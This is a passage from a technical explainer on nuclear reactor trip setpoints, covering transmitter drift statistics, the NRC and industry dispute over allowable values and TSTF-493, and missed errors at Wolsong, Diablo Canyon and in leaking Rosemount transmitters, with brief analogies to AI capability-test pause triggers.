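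A transmitter calibrated every 18 months provides only five data points in eight years, so engineers must pool data from similar instruments. Perry's engineers grouped instruments by manufacturer, model and range, then used a *t*-test to check whether the groups' averages were similar enough to merge them. They sometimes merged groups that failed the test if their calibration intervals differed, because drift that grows with time could have caused the difference. NRC reviewers warned against pooling instruments from different environments. A few transmitters drifting badly in a hot room could go unnoticed among dozens in cool ones.

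Pooling can also make the data look more plentiful than they are. A technician often checks a transmitter at nine points across its range, and if it reads high at one point, it will probably read high at the others. Ten such calibrations produce 90 numbers but only about ten independent ones. Treating all 90 as independent would reduce the 95/95 multiplier from 3.38 to 2.25, making the allowance a third too small. Perry's engineers avoided this by counting calibrations instead of points.

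**Outliers.** The largest group, one model of Rosemount transmitter, had 6,088 data points. Two calibrations, on different transmitters, showed extreme drift. They contributed less than 0.3 percent of the points but raised the standard deviation at the top of the range from 0.478 to 1.110 percent. If every calibration had nine points, there were about 676 calibrations, and the standard deviation would be multiplied by about 2.05 to get the drift allowance. The allowance would then be 2.3 percent of span with the two calibrations and 1.0 percent without them.

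NRC reviewers held that a statistical test should only flag an outlier. To remove one, engineers needed a documented cause, such as a transcription error, faulty test equipment or a failed instrument. FENOC removed both calibrations without identifying such a cause at the time, and acknowledged that this made the result less conservative. The plant later classed both transmitters as failed and replaced them, which makes the decision easier to defend. But FENOC's main argument was that keeping the calibrations would have widened the drift limits so much that the plant's monitoring would miss future problems.

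**Normality.** The multipliers assume a bell curve, so engineers compare the data with one. In a chi-squared test, they sort the measured changes into ranges and compare the observed number *O* in each range with the number *E* that a bell curve predicts:

χ² = sum of (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

A large total means a poor fit. The Rosemount data were far from a bell curve before FENOC removed the outliers, with 94 percent of the points within one standard deviation of the mean instead of the expected 68 percent. Most transmitters had hardly drifted, while a few had drifted a lot. Removing outliers can make such data pass a normality test, which is another reason the reviewers distrusted the practice.

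**Time dependence.** Engineers also need to know whether the spread of the changes grows with the time between calibrations. A straight line fitted to the changes themselves doesn't show this, because it tracks their average. If transmitters move by up to 1 psi either way in six months and up to 3 psi either way in two years, the average is zero both times, so the line is flat even though the spread has tripled. NRC reviewers called it circular reasoning to use such a line to rule out time dependence.

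Perry's engineers compared the standard deviations for different calibration intervals and fitted lines to the absolute values of the changes. Most of their data came from intervals of 18 months or less. To get longer ones, they sometimes joined successive intervals in which nobody had adjusted the instrument, subtracting the first as-left value from the last as-found value. Where they had too little data for a proper test, they assumed that drift grew with time.

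**The tolerance interval.** Finally, the engineers multiplied the standard deviation by the 95/95 multiplier. If the average change was far enough from zero, they treated it as a bias. In one of FENOC's examples, the random errors are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.150 percent and the average drift is 0.337 percent:

√(0.5² + 0.9² + 1.150²) + 0.337 = 1.88 percent

Leaving out the average would give 1.54 percent.

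The engineers still had to extend the result to 30 months. They left it unchanged where they could show that drift did not depend on time. Where they could not rule out time dependence, they multiplied the result by the square root of the ratio of the longer interval to the shorter, and where the evidence for time dependence was strong, they multiplied it by the ratio itself. A drift of 1 percent over 18 months became 1.00, 1.29 or 1.67 percent over 30 months.

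### Extrapolating from six months to two years

The choice between the last two methods caused a long dispute, because manufacturers often specify drift over a much shorter time than a plant needs. In its 2021 guide, the NRC gives the example of a transmitter with a drift specification of 0.25 percent of span per 6 months that has to run for 24 months between calibrations. If it drifts steadily in one direction, the four periods add up directly:

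4 × 0.25 = 1.0 percent

If the drift in each period is independent of the others, the squares add instead:

√(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 percent

Real drift could be anywhere between the two. If ρ is the correlation between the drift in any two periods, the total is 0.25 × √(4 + 12ρ), which gives 0.79 percent at ρ = 0.5.

In its 2014 draft, the NRC required the linear method and explicitly ruled out the square root. The staff author later explained why in the draft replies. A manufacturer could describe the same steady drift as 1 percent per year or as half a percent per 6 months, but the square-root method turns the second description into 0.71 percent per year, almost 30 percent too little. The problem gets worse as the periods get shorter:

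| Specification for the same steady drift | Square-root estimate for 24 months |
|---|---|
| 1.0% per 24 months | 1.0% |
| 0.5% per 12 months | 0.71% |
| 0.25% per 6 months | 0.50% |
| 0.042% per month | 0.20% |

The objection is a good reason not to use the square root automatically, since the answer should not depend on which period the manufacturer happened to print. But the objection assumes that drift is steady, which is the point in dispute. If drift were independent from one period to the next, 1 percent per year would correspond to 0.71 percent per 6 months, and the linear method would give the wrong answer. The specification alone is not enough to determine which method is right.

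Hutchins, writing for the industry, accepted that linear extrapolation was preferred but argued that it can produce unrealistically large drift figures over long intervals. In the same submission, the utility DTE commented that a General Electric method approved by the NRC already allowed square-root extrapolation for multiple six-month periods. Perry had also used General Electric's method, but its engineers applied square-root extrapolation where they could not rule out time dependence, without having shown that drift grew with the square root of time.

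Better evidence came from industry studies of how drift changes over time. According to the NRC staff author, preliminary results suggested that drift might not grow linearly with time for some devices. The author doubted that this would justify the square-root method but thought it might support another one. An unissued 2015 revision of the guide therefore kept linear extrapolation as the default but no longer ruled out any alternative in advance. Licensees could use one if they showed that it was reasonable, for example with plant data. That seems the right rule, because a plant with years of calibration records can check how its own instruments behave. The 2021 guide describes the disagreement without choosing a method.

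### One drift figure for two purposes

The choice of drift figure can have little effect on the setpoint. With this transmitter in the mPower channel, a drift of 1.0 percent of span is 11 psi and 0.5 percent is 5.5 psi. The channel uncertainty would differ by only 1.6 psi, at 30.3 psi with the larger figure and 28.7 psi with the smaller one, because the environmental allowance dominates both.

Engineers also use the drift figure to decide how much change to accept when technicians test the channel. Technicians test in ordinary conditions, so the large environmental error is mostly absent and drift makes up much more of the expected change. A generous drift figure protects the analytical limit by lowering the setpoint, but it also lets a failing transmitter pass the test.

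Suppose 95 percent of healthy transmitters change by no more than 5.5 psi between calibrations, following a bell curve, and a fault shifts one of them by a further 9 psi. The two possible limits would work out like this:

| Largest change accepted in the test | Healthy transmitters flagged | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 psi | 5% | 89% |
| 11 psi | about 0.01% | 24% |

An engineer who doubled the drift figure to be safe would miss the fault about three times out of four. Duke Energy argued in Hutchins's submission that overly large drift figures hide degradation. The NRC staff agreed about the conflict but drew a different conclusion about extrapolation. According to the 2018 industry standard, as quoted by the NRC, a conservative estimate errs high for channel uncertainty and low for test limits.

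Plant calibration records measure deviation, which usually overstates drift. The overstatement is acceptable in a setpoint calculation, but if engineers use the same figure in a test limit and then add the gauge's error, which the figure already includes, the limit will be too wide. Perry's engineers tried to prevent this by comparing their result with the combined allowance for drift, test equipment and setting tolerance.

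The sensible solution is to use one drift figure for the setpoint and another for monitoring. Perry could have kept its two extreme calibrations in the setpoint data and left them out of the monitoring data. The setpoint would then have allowed for transmitters that drift badly before anyone notices, and the tests would still have had a good chance of finding them. An AI pause trigger would need two figures as well, because a wide error allowance makes the trigger act earlier but is a poor standard for judging whether the capability test still works.

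### The Wolsong transmitters

At the Wolsong plant in South Korea, drift was much worse than the designers had expected. Its CANDU reactors each have two separate shutdown systems, and the designers chose different transmitters for the second system so that one fault would not disable both. Units 2, 3 and 4 each had 12 of these transmitters measuring the water level in the steam generators. The technical specifications required calibration only every three or four years.

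In August 1999, after about two years of operation, an inspector found transmitters beyond their allowable values. Zhu and colleagues, who worked for the South Korean nuclear safety institute, counted 22 out of 36, with eight in Unit 2, eight in Unit 3 and six in Unit 4. Some had drifted past the values assumed in the safety analysis. In Unit 4, transmitters were already out of range when staff made their first weekly comparison, after a few months of operation.

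If each transmitter independently had a 5 percent chance of being out of range, the chance of finding at least eight of the 12 out of range would be about one in 60 million, so bad luck cannot explain the result. Either the drift allowance was far too small or something was affecting the transmitters together. Technicians had found nine of Unit 2's transmitters out of range in December 1998 and calibrated all the channels, but eight were out of range again in 1999.

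Neither the plant nor the regulator fully understood the problem in 1998, partly because the calibration data were hard to get. The plant's weekly tests could not reveal it because they did not check the transmitters, only the electronics that compare the signal with the setpoint. Staff then began comparing the level signals from the two shutdown systems every week. If a signal was beyond its allowable value, they had to recalibrate the transmitter within a week.

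The plant also planned to change the calibration intervals and recalculate the allowances, while the manufacturer re-examined how excess pressure affected the transmitters. Staff tried a new calibration procedure to measure the effect of static pressure, the high pressure on both sides of the sensor in normal operation. If static pressure were the cause, the error would not strictly be drift, and more frequent calibration at low pressure would not remove it.

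Zhu and colleagues doubted that the plant could meet its existing test requirements without replacing the transmitters or changing the setpoint. They still supported using different equipment in the two systems, but only if the second system's transmitters performed as well as the first's or stayed within the designers' as-found limits. The weekly comparison depended on the equipment being different, because identical transmitters might have drifted together and still given matching readings.

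## The allowable value and the NRC dispute over Method 3

The Wolsong inspector judged each transmitter by its allowable value. If technicians find a setpoint beyond that value, they must treat the channel as faulty. For a high-pressure trip, the allowable value is below the analytical limit but above the setpoint, because some upward movement between tests is normal.

Engineers have to decide how much movement in a trip's setting to accept. The space between the allowable value and the analytical limit has to cover errors that a test in ordinary conditions can't show, such as those caused by a very hot room or an earthquake. In the early 2000s, NRC staff noticed that a widely available method could leave too little space, and the resulting dispute changed which number counts as the legal setting of a trip.

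### Three ways to calculate it

The Instrument Society of America, now the International Society of Automation, described three methods in a recommended practice of 1994. All of them depend on sorting a channel's errors into those that a test can reveal and those that it can't. In the mPower pressure channel, a test can reveal everything except the environmental error:

- Errors seen in the test: 15.1 psi
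- Errors not seen in the test: 27.5 psi
- Both together: √(15.1² + 27.5²) = 31.4 psi

Subtracting 31.4 psi from the analytical limit of 1047.0 psig gives the limiting trip setpoint of 1015.6 psig. For now, suppose the plant sets the channel at exactly this value, without the extra 55 psi that Arnholt added by judgement.

Methods 1 and 2 work back from the analytical limit. Engineers subtract only the errors that the test can't reveal:

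allowable value = 1047.0 − 27.5 = 1019.5 psig

Both methods give this allowable value, but their setpoints differ. Engineers can subtract the full 31.4 psi from the analytical limit, which gives 1015.6 psig, or subtract the other 15.1 psi from the allowable value, which gives a more conservative 1004.4 psig.

Method 3 starts from the setpoint instead. Engineers add the errors that the test can reveal:

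allowable value = 1015.6 + 15.1 = 1030.7 psig

This leaves only 1047.0 − 1030.7 = 16.3 psi to cover an environmental error of up to 27.5 psi, though it seems natural because a healthy channel should usually stay within 15.1 psi of where technicians left it.

The shortfall comes from the square root. The combined allowance of 31.4 psi is smaller than 15.1 + 27.5 = 42.6 psi because the two groups of errors are unlikely to reach their limits together. Once technicians find the channel 15.1 psi high, though, one group has already reached its limit. The full 27.5 psi may still be to come, and Method 3 has kept only what remains of the combined allowance. If *T* stands for the errors seen in the test and *N* for those not seen, then

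shortfall = *T* + *N* − √(*T*² + *N*²)

For the mPower channel, the shortfall is 11.2 psi, which is also the difference between the two allowable values. The shortfall almost disappears if one group is much smaller than the other. If both groups were 20 psi, Method 3 would leave 8.3 psi to cover 20 psi.

Suppose technicians find the setpoint at 1030.7 psig and leave it there. If the environmental error is normally distributed, its standard deviation is 27.5 / 1.96 = 14.0 psi. The 16.3 psi between the setpoint and the analytical limit is then 1.16 standard deviations, so the channel would trip beyond the limit about 12 percent of the time. With the setpoint at 1019.5 psig, it would do so 2.5 percent of the time.

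### Why mPower's own value is safe

The mPower report gives an allowable value of 975.7 psig. This is the nominal setpoint of 960.6 psig plus 15.1 psi, so Arnholt used the same construction as Method 3. The result is safe because of where the addition starts:

| Allowable value | psig | Space below the analytical limit (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods 1 and 2 | 1019.5 | 27.5 |
| Method 3, from the limiting trip setpoint | 1030.7 | 16.3 |
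| mPower, from the nominal trip setpoint | 975.7 | 71.3 |

The 55 psi margin is about five times the shortfall. Even 15.1 psi, the smallest margin the revised mPower report permits, would be enough, because the allowable value would then be no higher than the limiting trip setpoint.

Method 3 is therefore dangerous only for a plant that sets its channels close to the limiting trip setpoint. These are the plants with the least room above normal operation, so they have the strongest reason to use all of it.

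### Which number is the legal setting

US rules require a limiting safety system setting that makes the trip act before a safety limit is exceeded. They don't specify whether that setting is the value at which technicians leave the channel or the furthest value at which they are allowed to find it, called the allowable value. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent panel that advises the NRC, described an existing disagreement about this in *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999). The 1994 industry standard allowed either value, or both. NRC staff had chosen the allowable value for their standard technical specifications.

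Westinghouse argued that only the trip setpoint could be the legal setting, because technicians control where they leave a channel but not where they will find it at the next test. In its view, a plant could keep running only on the assumption that technicians had left the channel within the calibration tolerance around its nominal setpoint, and the allowable value described only where they later found it.

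The committee reported that all parties agreed this was not a safety issue, although some held strong views. It recommended issuing the NRC's revised guide, which did not rule out Westinghouse's position. It also blamed earlier setpoint problems partly on the lack of a consistent definition of the allowable value.

The NRC's own staff did not all agree either. NRC's *Forwards official case file for DPO-99-1* (2020) records a request, under the agency's formal procedure for differing opinions, to review concerns about setpoints and allowable values. In a March 1996 memo in NRC records, the writer apologized for "several brash comments" at a meeting about instrumentation requirements with Westinghouse and plant owners.

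### The challenge and the simulation

In September 2002, while reviewing one plant's application, NRC staff said that some of the 1994 methods could produce allowable values that were not conservative, depending on the instrument's history and on where the plant's calibration procedure let technicians leave the setpoint. This account comes from the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), which later drafted the settlement.

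The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) defended the industry's position in a December 2003 white paper. NRC staff set out their view of the problem in June 2004, then began telling licensees who wanted to change their settings that Method 3 was unacceptable unless modified.

In November 2004, NEI objected that the staff had earlier described Method 3 as neither an immediate safety issue nor a compliance issue, and now seemed to be reversing that position. NEI argued that before adopting a new interpretation, the NRC should carry out the analysis required by the backfit rule, which limits the agency's power to impose new requirements on existing plants.

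In December 2004 NEI submitted a review by the engineering firm MPR Associates. MPR had run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random errors many times and counts the outcomes. MPR concluded that Method 3 raised no general safety concern, because the trip setpoint, not the allowable value, protects the analytical limit. It added that tight recalibration tolerances keep setpoint drift small in practice.

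The mPower numbers support this argument. If technicians return the channel to 1015.6 psig after every test, it starts each interval with the full 31.4 psi available. The chance of a late trip at the end of the interval is then 2.5 percent, whether the allowable value is 1019.5 or 1030.7 psig. The allowable value affects which channels technicians declare faulty but does not change where a healthy channel starts. The 12 percent figure applies only to a channel that has already moved to the allowable value.

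### The missing requirement

The staff replied in March 2005 with a letter, NRC's *Instrumentation, Systems, and Automation Society S67.04 Methods for Determining Trip Setpoints* (2005). They agreed that setting a channel at or below the calculated setpoint is what protects the safety limit. They objected that technical specifications based on allowable values did not require licensees to do this. Many plants did reset their channels, but under their own procedures rather than the technical specifications.

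The gap matters most when a channel drifts steadily in one direction. Suppose the mPower channel starts at 1015.6 psig and moves up by 5 psi between tests. Technicians find it at 1020.6, then 1025.6, then 1030.6 psig. All three readings are within Method 3's allowable value of 1030.7 psig, so a technical specification containing only that number would let them leave the channel as it was each time. By the following test it would have reached 1035.6 psig, with 11.4 psi left to cover the environmental error, and would trip late about 21 percent of the time. If technicians had reset the channel after every test, it would never have gone above 1020.6 psig, where it would trip late about 3 percent of the time.

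Methods 1 and 2 would have caught this channel at the first test, since 1020.6 is above 1019.5. But channels would still need to be reset under these methods, because a channel left at 1019.5 psig has enough room for the environmental error on that day but not for another 18 months of drift. By the end of the next interval, its chance of a late trip would be about 4 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

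NRC staff called their proposed solution "method independent" because it would no longer matter whether Method 3 was an acceptable way to calculate a limit. If the licence required technicians to reset the channel, the setpoint itself would become the legal limit. The staff declined to discuss the method further, saying this would divert effort from fixing the technical specifications.

MPR's conclusion holds for a plant that resets its channels, and the staff had no evidence that plants were generally failing to do so. But the staff were right that a licence is supposed to guarantee protection even if a plant later stops resetting them. If nobody has to correct a value within the tolerance, the limit of the tolerance can become the setting in practice. An AI pause trigger would have the same weakness if developers could repeatedly accept results slightly over the threshold because they were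 within the test's margin of error.

### Industry's complaint about the process

The March 2005 letter set three conditions for licensees with pending applications. They had to commit to adopting the final change to the technical specifications and to judging each tested channel against its previous as-left value, with an allowance for test errors. They also had to add a footnote to the settings they were changing, requiring technicians to return each one to the tolerance band around its setpoint.

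NEI had asked the NRC staff to withdraw their questions until the permanent change was ready. The staff kept the questions open and planned to state their position publicly. In July 2006 NEI asked them to defer the statement, partly because it might constrain the negotiations over the new technical specifications, would cost licensees review fees and could significantly affect plant operations.

The NRC replied that there had already been many public meetings, and that a written position might bring the two sides closer (NRC, 2006). It was confident licensees understood that the document would not require any action or written response. It also said that the issues raised no safety concern requiring immediate action. It published the document on August 24, 2006, as Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17.

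Two years later, NEI complained that the summary had become a requirement in practice. When the owner of the Monticello plant in Minnesota applied for a large power increase in 2008, NRC staff said they would not accept the application for review unless the owner committed to following the summary's guidance on setpoints.

NEI also accused the staff of repeatedly changing their interpretation of the same rule, shifting their concern from Method 3 to calibration and then to the number of trips the rule covered. In May 2008 the staff had concluded that the rule's requirements for safety settings could cover every automatic function in the technical specifications that deals with an expected disturbance or a design-basis accident. NEI argued that the duty to protect safety limits applied only to expected disturbances.

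The staff denied having reversed themselves. In their 2005 letter, they wrote that they had never declared that Method 3 complied with the rule, only that they had not yet decided. That may be accurate, but they had changed their position on the larger question of which value was the legal setting. In 1999 their standard technical specifications treated the allowable value as the legal setting, over Westinghouse's objection. By 2006 they held that it was the limiting trip setpoint, which is close to what Westinghouse had argued.

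The new reading is better engineering, since a limit on the setting technicians find cannot by itself control the setting they leave. NEI still had a fair complaint about how the change was made, because calling a document optional makes little difference if a licensee cannot get an application reviewed without following it.

### Resetting and the as-found tolerance

TSTF-493, a model change to the technical specifications, settled the dispute. In the second revision of the proposal, TSTF called it a compromise and said the industry did not share the NRC's concern. The change adds two notes to the tests of the affected trips.

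One note requires technicians to reset the channel to within the as-left tolerance, a narrow band around the setpoint. If they can't, they must declare the channel inoperable, which means the plant can no longer rely on it. For the mPower channel, the band is the ±5.5 psi already allowed for the calibration setting.

The other note introduces the as-found tolerance, a band on both sides of a reference value within which technicians should find a healthy channel. If the channel is outside the band, they must check that it works properly before returning it to service, even if it has not reached the allowable value.

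The second band solves a problem that a generous safety margin creates. Suppose that the mPower channel is set at 960.6 psig and its allowable value is 1019.5 psig, worked back from the analytical limit. The setpoint could then rise by 58.9 psi before it failed the old test. A healthy channel should usually move by no more than 15.1 psi, so a channel that had moved by 50 psi would almost certainly be faulty and would still pass. With the two notes, there are four possible results:

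| Technicians find the setpoint at | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 955.1 to 966.1 psig | They record the value |
| 945.5 to 955.1 psig, or 966.1 to 975.7 psig | They reset the channel |
| Below 945.5 psig, or 975.7 to 1019.5 psig | They check that the channel works properly and reset it, and the plant investigates further |
| Above 1019.5 psig | The channel is inoperable until they have reset it and finished any necessary evaluation |

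With mPower's own allowable value of 975.7 psig, the channel would become inoperable as soon as it rose above the as-found tolerance, so the investigation in the third row would apply only to channels that had moved down.

A channel found at 940 psig would trip early, which is safe for the reactor. It still needs investigation, because an instrument that has moved 20 psi down for no known reason could move 20 psi up next time. The allowable value limits error only in the upward direction, so checking the channel against it would not reveal the problem.

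Each note helps technicians find a fault that they could miss using only the other. If they compare each reading with the last as-left value, the channel that rises by 5 psi between tests never leaves the as-found tolerance. But they have to reset it when they find it 10 psi above its setpoint at the second test. A channel that jumps by 20 psi but is easy to reset would satisfy the resetting rule, and only the as-found tolerance would show that something was wrong.

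### How wide the band should be

TSTF accepts several ways of calculating the as-found tolerance, provided that the result is small enough to detect abnormal behaviour. One is to combine the instrument's basic accuracy, the error in the test equipment, the error in reading it and the expected drift. Using the sensor's figures for the mPower channel, and leaving out any reading error, gives

√(2.75² + 0.69² + 13.75²) = 14.0 psi

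This is slightly narrower than Arnholt's 15.1 psi, mainly because it leaves out the 5.5 psi setting tolerance. Licensees must justify any additional errors they include. A temperature effect, for example, may belong in the band if the room's temperature changes between calibrations.

Technicians may compare the as-found value with the last as-left value or with the intended setpoint, but TSTF allows comparison with the setpoint only if the as-left tolerance is no larger than the combined accuracy, test equipment and reading errors. In the mPower channel, the as-left tolerance of 5.5 psi is about twice those combined errors, so technicians would have to use the last as-left value. If they used the setpoint, an offset left by the previous calibration could hide drift in the opposite direction.

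NRC staff worried that some plants had as-left tolerances much wider than technicians needed, which could hide a failing instrument. TSTF pointed out that wide tolerances let technicians adjust the channel less often, so the plant gets a longer record of how the instrument behaves without adjustment. This record is useful for estimating drift, as long as the plant analyses the changes between successive calibrations.

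The notes don't apply to every device. A float switch or limit switch either operates or it doesn't, and a change in its test result probably means the switch has moved. Purely digital logic shouldn't change between tests, so a comparison would reveal only errors in the test equipment.

### What happened to Method 3

The settlement still allows Method 3. TSTF accepts an allowable value from any of the three methods, provided the plant resets its channels and checks them against an as-found tolerance. The mPower example suggests that this is reasonable, although a plant with little spare margin would still be wise to work back from the analytical limit. Under Method 3, a channel found at 1030 psig would be acceptable even though it may have been unable to protect the reactor in an earthquake that day.

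In May 2010 the NRC announced that plants could adopt the fourth revision of TSTF-493. Under its Option B, a licensee can move the setpoints and allowable values from the technical specifications to its safety analysis report. It can then change the numbers without a licence amendment if it uses an NRC-approved calculation method and follows the agency's rules for such changes. In return, the technical specifications must contain a setpoint control programme with the rules for testing and resetting.

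The dispute began because an important instruction was missing from the licence. Option B adds that instruction and removes only the numbers. In their guidance for applicants, NRC staff also ask for as-found tolerances that are "conservatively small, but practically-applied". The programme covers some functions that respond to design-basis events without directly protecting a safety limit, so the staff got at least part of the wider scope that NEI had opposed.

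The 2021 guide keeps this approach. NRC staff explain that many older allowable values had no consistent, formal analysis behind them, and that the as-found tolerance is now the benchmark for judging a channel. The 2018 industry standard changed its diagram accordingly and no longer shows how the allowable value relates to the nominal setpoint.

### The nonconcurrence

Paul Rebstock filed a nonconcurrence on the replacement for the 2014 draft. A nonconcurrence is a formal disagreement that NRC employees can file against a document the agency is preparing. An NRC meeting agenda lists its subjects as the replacement draft's acceptance of single-sided setpoints and its treatment of "temporal extrapolation", which means projecting drift over longer periods. Both affect the size of the channel uncertainty, so they would matter even if a plant reset every channel perfectly.

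During the public comment period in 2020, an anonymous commenter noted that six of the eight documents cited in the nonconcurrence were not public, and asked for them so that readers could understand the concerns. NRC staff agreed to release them. The documents included the draft replies of about 2015, in which the staff author had described two legal settings for each trip, one limiting where technicians may find the setpoint and the other where they may leave it.

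## Errors that were missing from the calculation

The NRC and the industry argued for years about one-sided setpoints, drift and allowable values, all of which involved errors that engineers had already listed. The square-root formula doesn't protect against errors that engineers haven't included in it. Two such errors, one from the vessel around the sensor and one from inside the sensor, affected trips at several US plants.

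### A plate in the steam generator

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot coolant flows through tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water, which carries the heat away as steam. If that supply stops, the water level in the steam generator falls. When the level reaches a low setpoint, the protection system trips the reactor and starts auxiliary pumps to refill the steam generator.

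Transmitters measure the water level by the difference in pressure between two taps in the vessel, because a taller column of water presses harder on the lower tap. Westinghouse steam generators have a horizontal plate between the taps, with holes that let water separated from the steam drain back down. NRC's *Information Notice 2002-10, Supplement 1* (2002) explains that when the level drops at high power, steam pushes up through the holes and pressure builds beneath the plate. This extra pressure has the same effect on the transmitters as extra water, so the level reads too high.

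At Diablo Canyon, a two-unit plant in California, the uncertainty calculation had a category for effects outside the instrument, such as changes in water density. It had no entry for the plate, so it effectively assumed that the pressure loss was zero. In 1989 the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), lowered the trip setpoint from its original 15 percent of the safety instruments' range to 7.2 percent to reduce needless trips. PG&E justified the change with more accurate transmitters and an improved calculation, according to its *License Amendment Request 03-12* (2003).

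On February 9, 2002, a valve failed shut at full power and cut off the water to one of Unit 2's steam generators. The level reading on the narrow-range safety instruments fell to 7.5 percent, just above the trip setpoint, and stayed there. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 54 seconds after the valve closed. At that moment, a wide-range instrument, which covers almost the whole water column, showed about 16 percent, and it later fell to 10 percent, according to NRC's *Information Notice 2002-10* (2002). The bottom of the narrow range is at about 75 percent on the wide scale, so the safety instruments should have been at the bottom of their scale.

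The reading probably levelled off because a transmitter cannot register any further fall once the water is below its lower tap. Only the false signal from the plate remains. Westinghouse put this error at up to about 9 percent of the narrow range. Ignoring other errors, the true level at the trip is the setpoint minus the bias:

7.2 − 9 = −1.8 percent

15 − 9 = 6 percent

The first result is below the range, so the trip can't occur until the steam flow drops and the bias shrinks. In simulator runs described in the NRC inspection report *Diablo Canyon* (2002), this delayed the trip by 30 to 40 seconds, to about the time the steam generator boiled dry.

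### How the error came to light

Westinghouse had found the effect in 1998, while evaluating replacement steam generators with computer models that did not exist when it designed the originals. It allowed for the plate in the new designs. According to the notice, Westinghouse began to assess the older designs in late 1999, although the inspection report gives 2001 as the year it recognized the problem in them. Westinghouse was about to warn plants when the valve failed.

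PG&E's staff could have found the problem that day. They calculated that about three-quarters of the water had boiled away, which would have put the level far below the narrow range. But they trusted the narrow-range instruments and decided that the wide-range one was reading low because technicians had calibrated it for cold conditions. They also left blank three pages of the review procedure for recording the highest and lowest values of important plant variables, and Unit 2 restarted the next day.

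Westinghouse told PG&E about the missing error on February 14. Operators reduced both units to 60 percent power, where the old setpoint still worked, and the plant raised the setpoint to 15 percent a day later. Three other plants found the same omission:

| Plant | Setpoint before | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon | 7.2% | Cut power to 60%, then raised the setpoint to 15% |
| Callaway | 14.8% | Began cutting power to below 30% |
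| Salem | 9% | Cut power to 38% |
| Sequoyah | 10.7% | Switched to a 15% setpoint already built into the system |

Callaway's setpoint was almost as high as Diablo Canyon's new one but still did not cover the error. Analytical limits differ between plants, so a setpoint that looks cautious at one may leave no margin at another.

PG&E's revised calculation added five terms for effects outside the instrument, and the term for the plate was the largest. The calculation still combined errors in the same way.

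The NRC rated the problem as having very low safety significance. If the operators had not acted, the overtemperature and overpower ΔT trips would have protected the fuel and the coolant system. The agency estimated that the valve failure had about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage.

### Would a larger random allowance have helped?

Diablo Canyon's allowances for this channel are proprietary, but suppose that the listed random errors came to 7 percent of span at 95 percent coverage and followed a bell curve. These are some ways in which engineers might have made the total larger:

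| Treatment | Total allowance (percent of span) |
|---|---|
| Listed errors only, 95% coverage | 7.0 |
| Listed errors only, 99% coverage | 9.2 |
| Listed errors only, 99.9% coverage | 11.8 |
| Plate included under the square root | 11.4 |
| Plate added in full as a bias | 16.0 |

Even 99.9 percent coverage would have added only about half of the missing 9 points. Engineers would have had to more than double the random allowance to cover the plate's effect, and nothing in their data gave them a reason to. The percentages describe how well the allowance covers errors in the data, which did not include the plate's effect. Calibration could not have revealed it either, because it checks the transmitter against a known pressure, and the transmitter measured pressure correctly. The mistake was in converting the pressure difference to a water level.

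Spare margin would have helped PG&E. If it had left the setpoint at 15 percent when it installed the better transmitters, it would already have had the setpoint it adopted in 2002. Giving up that margin was legitimate, because the instruments had improved. But better knowledge of the listed errors is not evidence that the list is complete, so giving up all the margin gained from better instruments leaves the plant more exposed to any errors missing from it.

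PG&E also soon had less need for the room it had gained. The plant installed a digital feedwater control system in 1990 and later added a time delay to the trip at low power. Because of these and some operating changes, PG&E did not expect the return to 15 percent to cause more trips.

### Oil leaking from pressure transmitters

Rosemount, a US manufacturer, supplied many of the pressure transmitters in nuclear plants. These transmitters have a sealed sensing module filled with silicone oil, which passes the pressure on to the sensing element. In some of them, a glass-to-metal seal failed and the oil slowly leaked out.

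Drift allowances were valid only if transmitters kept behaving much like the healthy ones in the records and ordinary checks soon revealed any that broke. Leaking transmitters could violate both conditions. They drifted, responded slowly and sometimes could not respond over their full range. NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) warned that such a failure could be hard to detect during operation. The failure could also affect several channels at once, since plants often used the same transmitter model in all of them.

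The problem surfaced at Millstone 3, where five of the 12 transmitters measuring coolant flow failed during the first operating cycle. NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-42* (1989) reports that operators noticed the signals moving away from those of the other channels. The signals also contained less noise than usual, which can make a failing sensor look unusually steady.

All five failures were in the unsafe direction, according to Northeast Utilities' *Report of Substantial Safety Hazard* (1988). Each of the four coolant loops had three transmitters, and a trip needed signals from two of the three. With five failures in four loops, at least one loop must have had two. Partly by luck, failures in the same loop never overlapped, so the trip always remained available.

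Rosemount told the utility that the failures were random, even though the transmitters were the same model and had similar serial numbers. Rosemount already knew about oil loss by then. In 1994 NRC inspectors reported an apparent violation because between about August 1984 and December 1988 the company had not informed all its customers about it.

By March 1990 Rosemount had confirmed about 91 failures, and NRC's *Bulletin 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) added about 50 more. Rosemount first identified suspect manufacturing lots, which eventually included about 1,700 transmitters, but many failures occurred outside those lots. An industry survey then showed that high operating pressure was the most important factor. Time in service was second, and failure rates were higher before a transmitter had accumulated 60,000 psi-months (for example, 30 months at 2,000 psi). In 1990 NRC staff had rejected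 a criterion based on pressure and time, but they accepted it after they had the survey data.

### How much drift the margin could absorb

The 1989 notice lists drift of about a quarter of a percent or more per month among the symptoms. If a transmitter in the mPower pressure channel drifted low by 0.25 percent of span each month, its error would grow by 2.75 psi a month and use up the 13.75 psi drift allowance in five months. Leaving out all other errors, the channel would trip at these true pressures:

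| Months since calibration | Drift (psi) | Set at 1015.6 psig | Set at 960.6 psig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.8 | 1029.4 | 974.4 |
| 12 | 33.0 | 1048.6 | 993.6 |
| 18 | 49.5 | 1065.1 | 1010.1 |
| 30 | 82.5 | 1098.1 | 1043.1 |

A channel set at the limiting trip setpoint would pass the analytical limit of 1047.0 psig within a year. With Arnholt's extra 55 psi, the channel would still have margin for its other errors at 18 months, but almost none at 30 months.

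A larger allowance could therefore have covered the drift for a while, at least at this rate, but not the other symptoms. If a transmitter's output stops rising at 900 psig, the channel will never reach a setpoint of 960 psig, and lowering the setpoint to 900 psig would put it within a few psi of normal operating pressure.

Finding failures quickly works better. Suppose each of the three transmitters in a loop has an independent 2 percent chance of failing each month, and only a periodic test reveals a failure. With a test every 18 months, at least two would be in a failed state about 8 percent of the time. With a monthly test, the figure would be about 0.04 percent.

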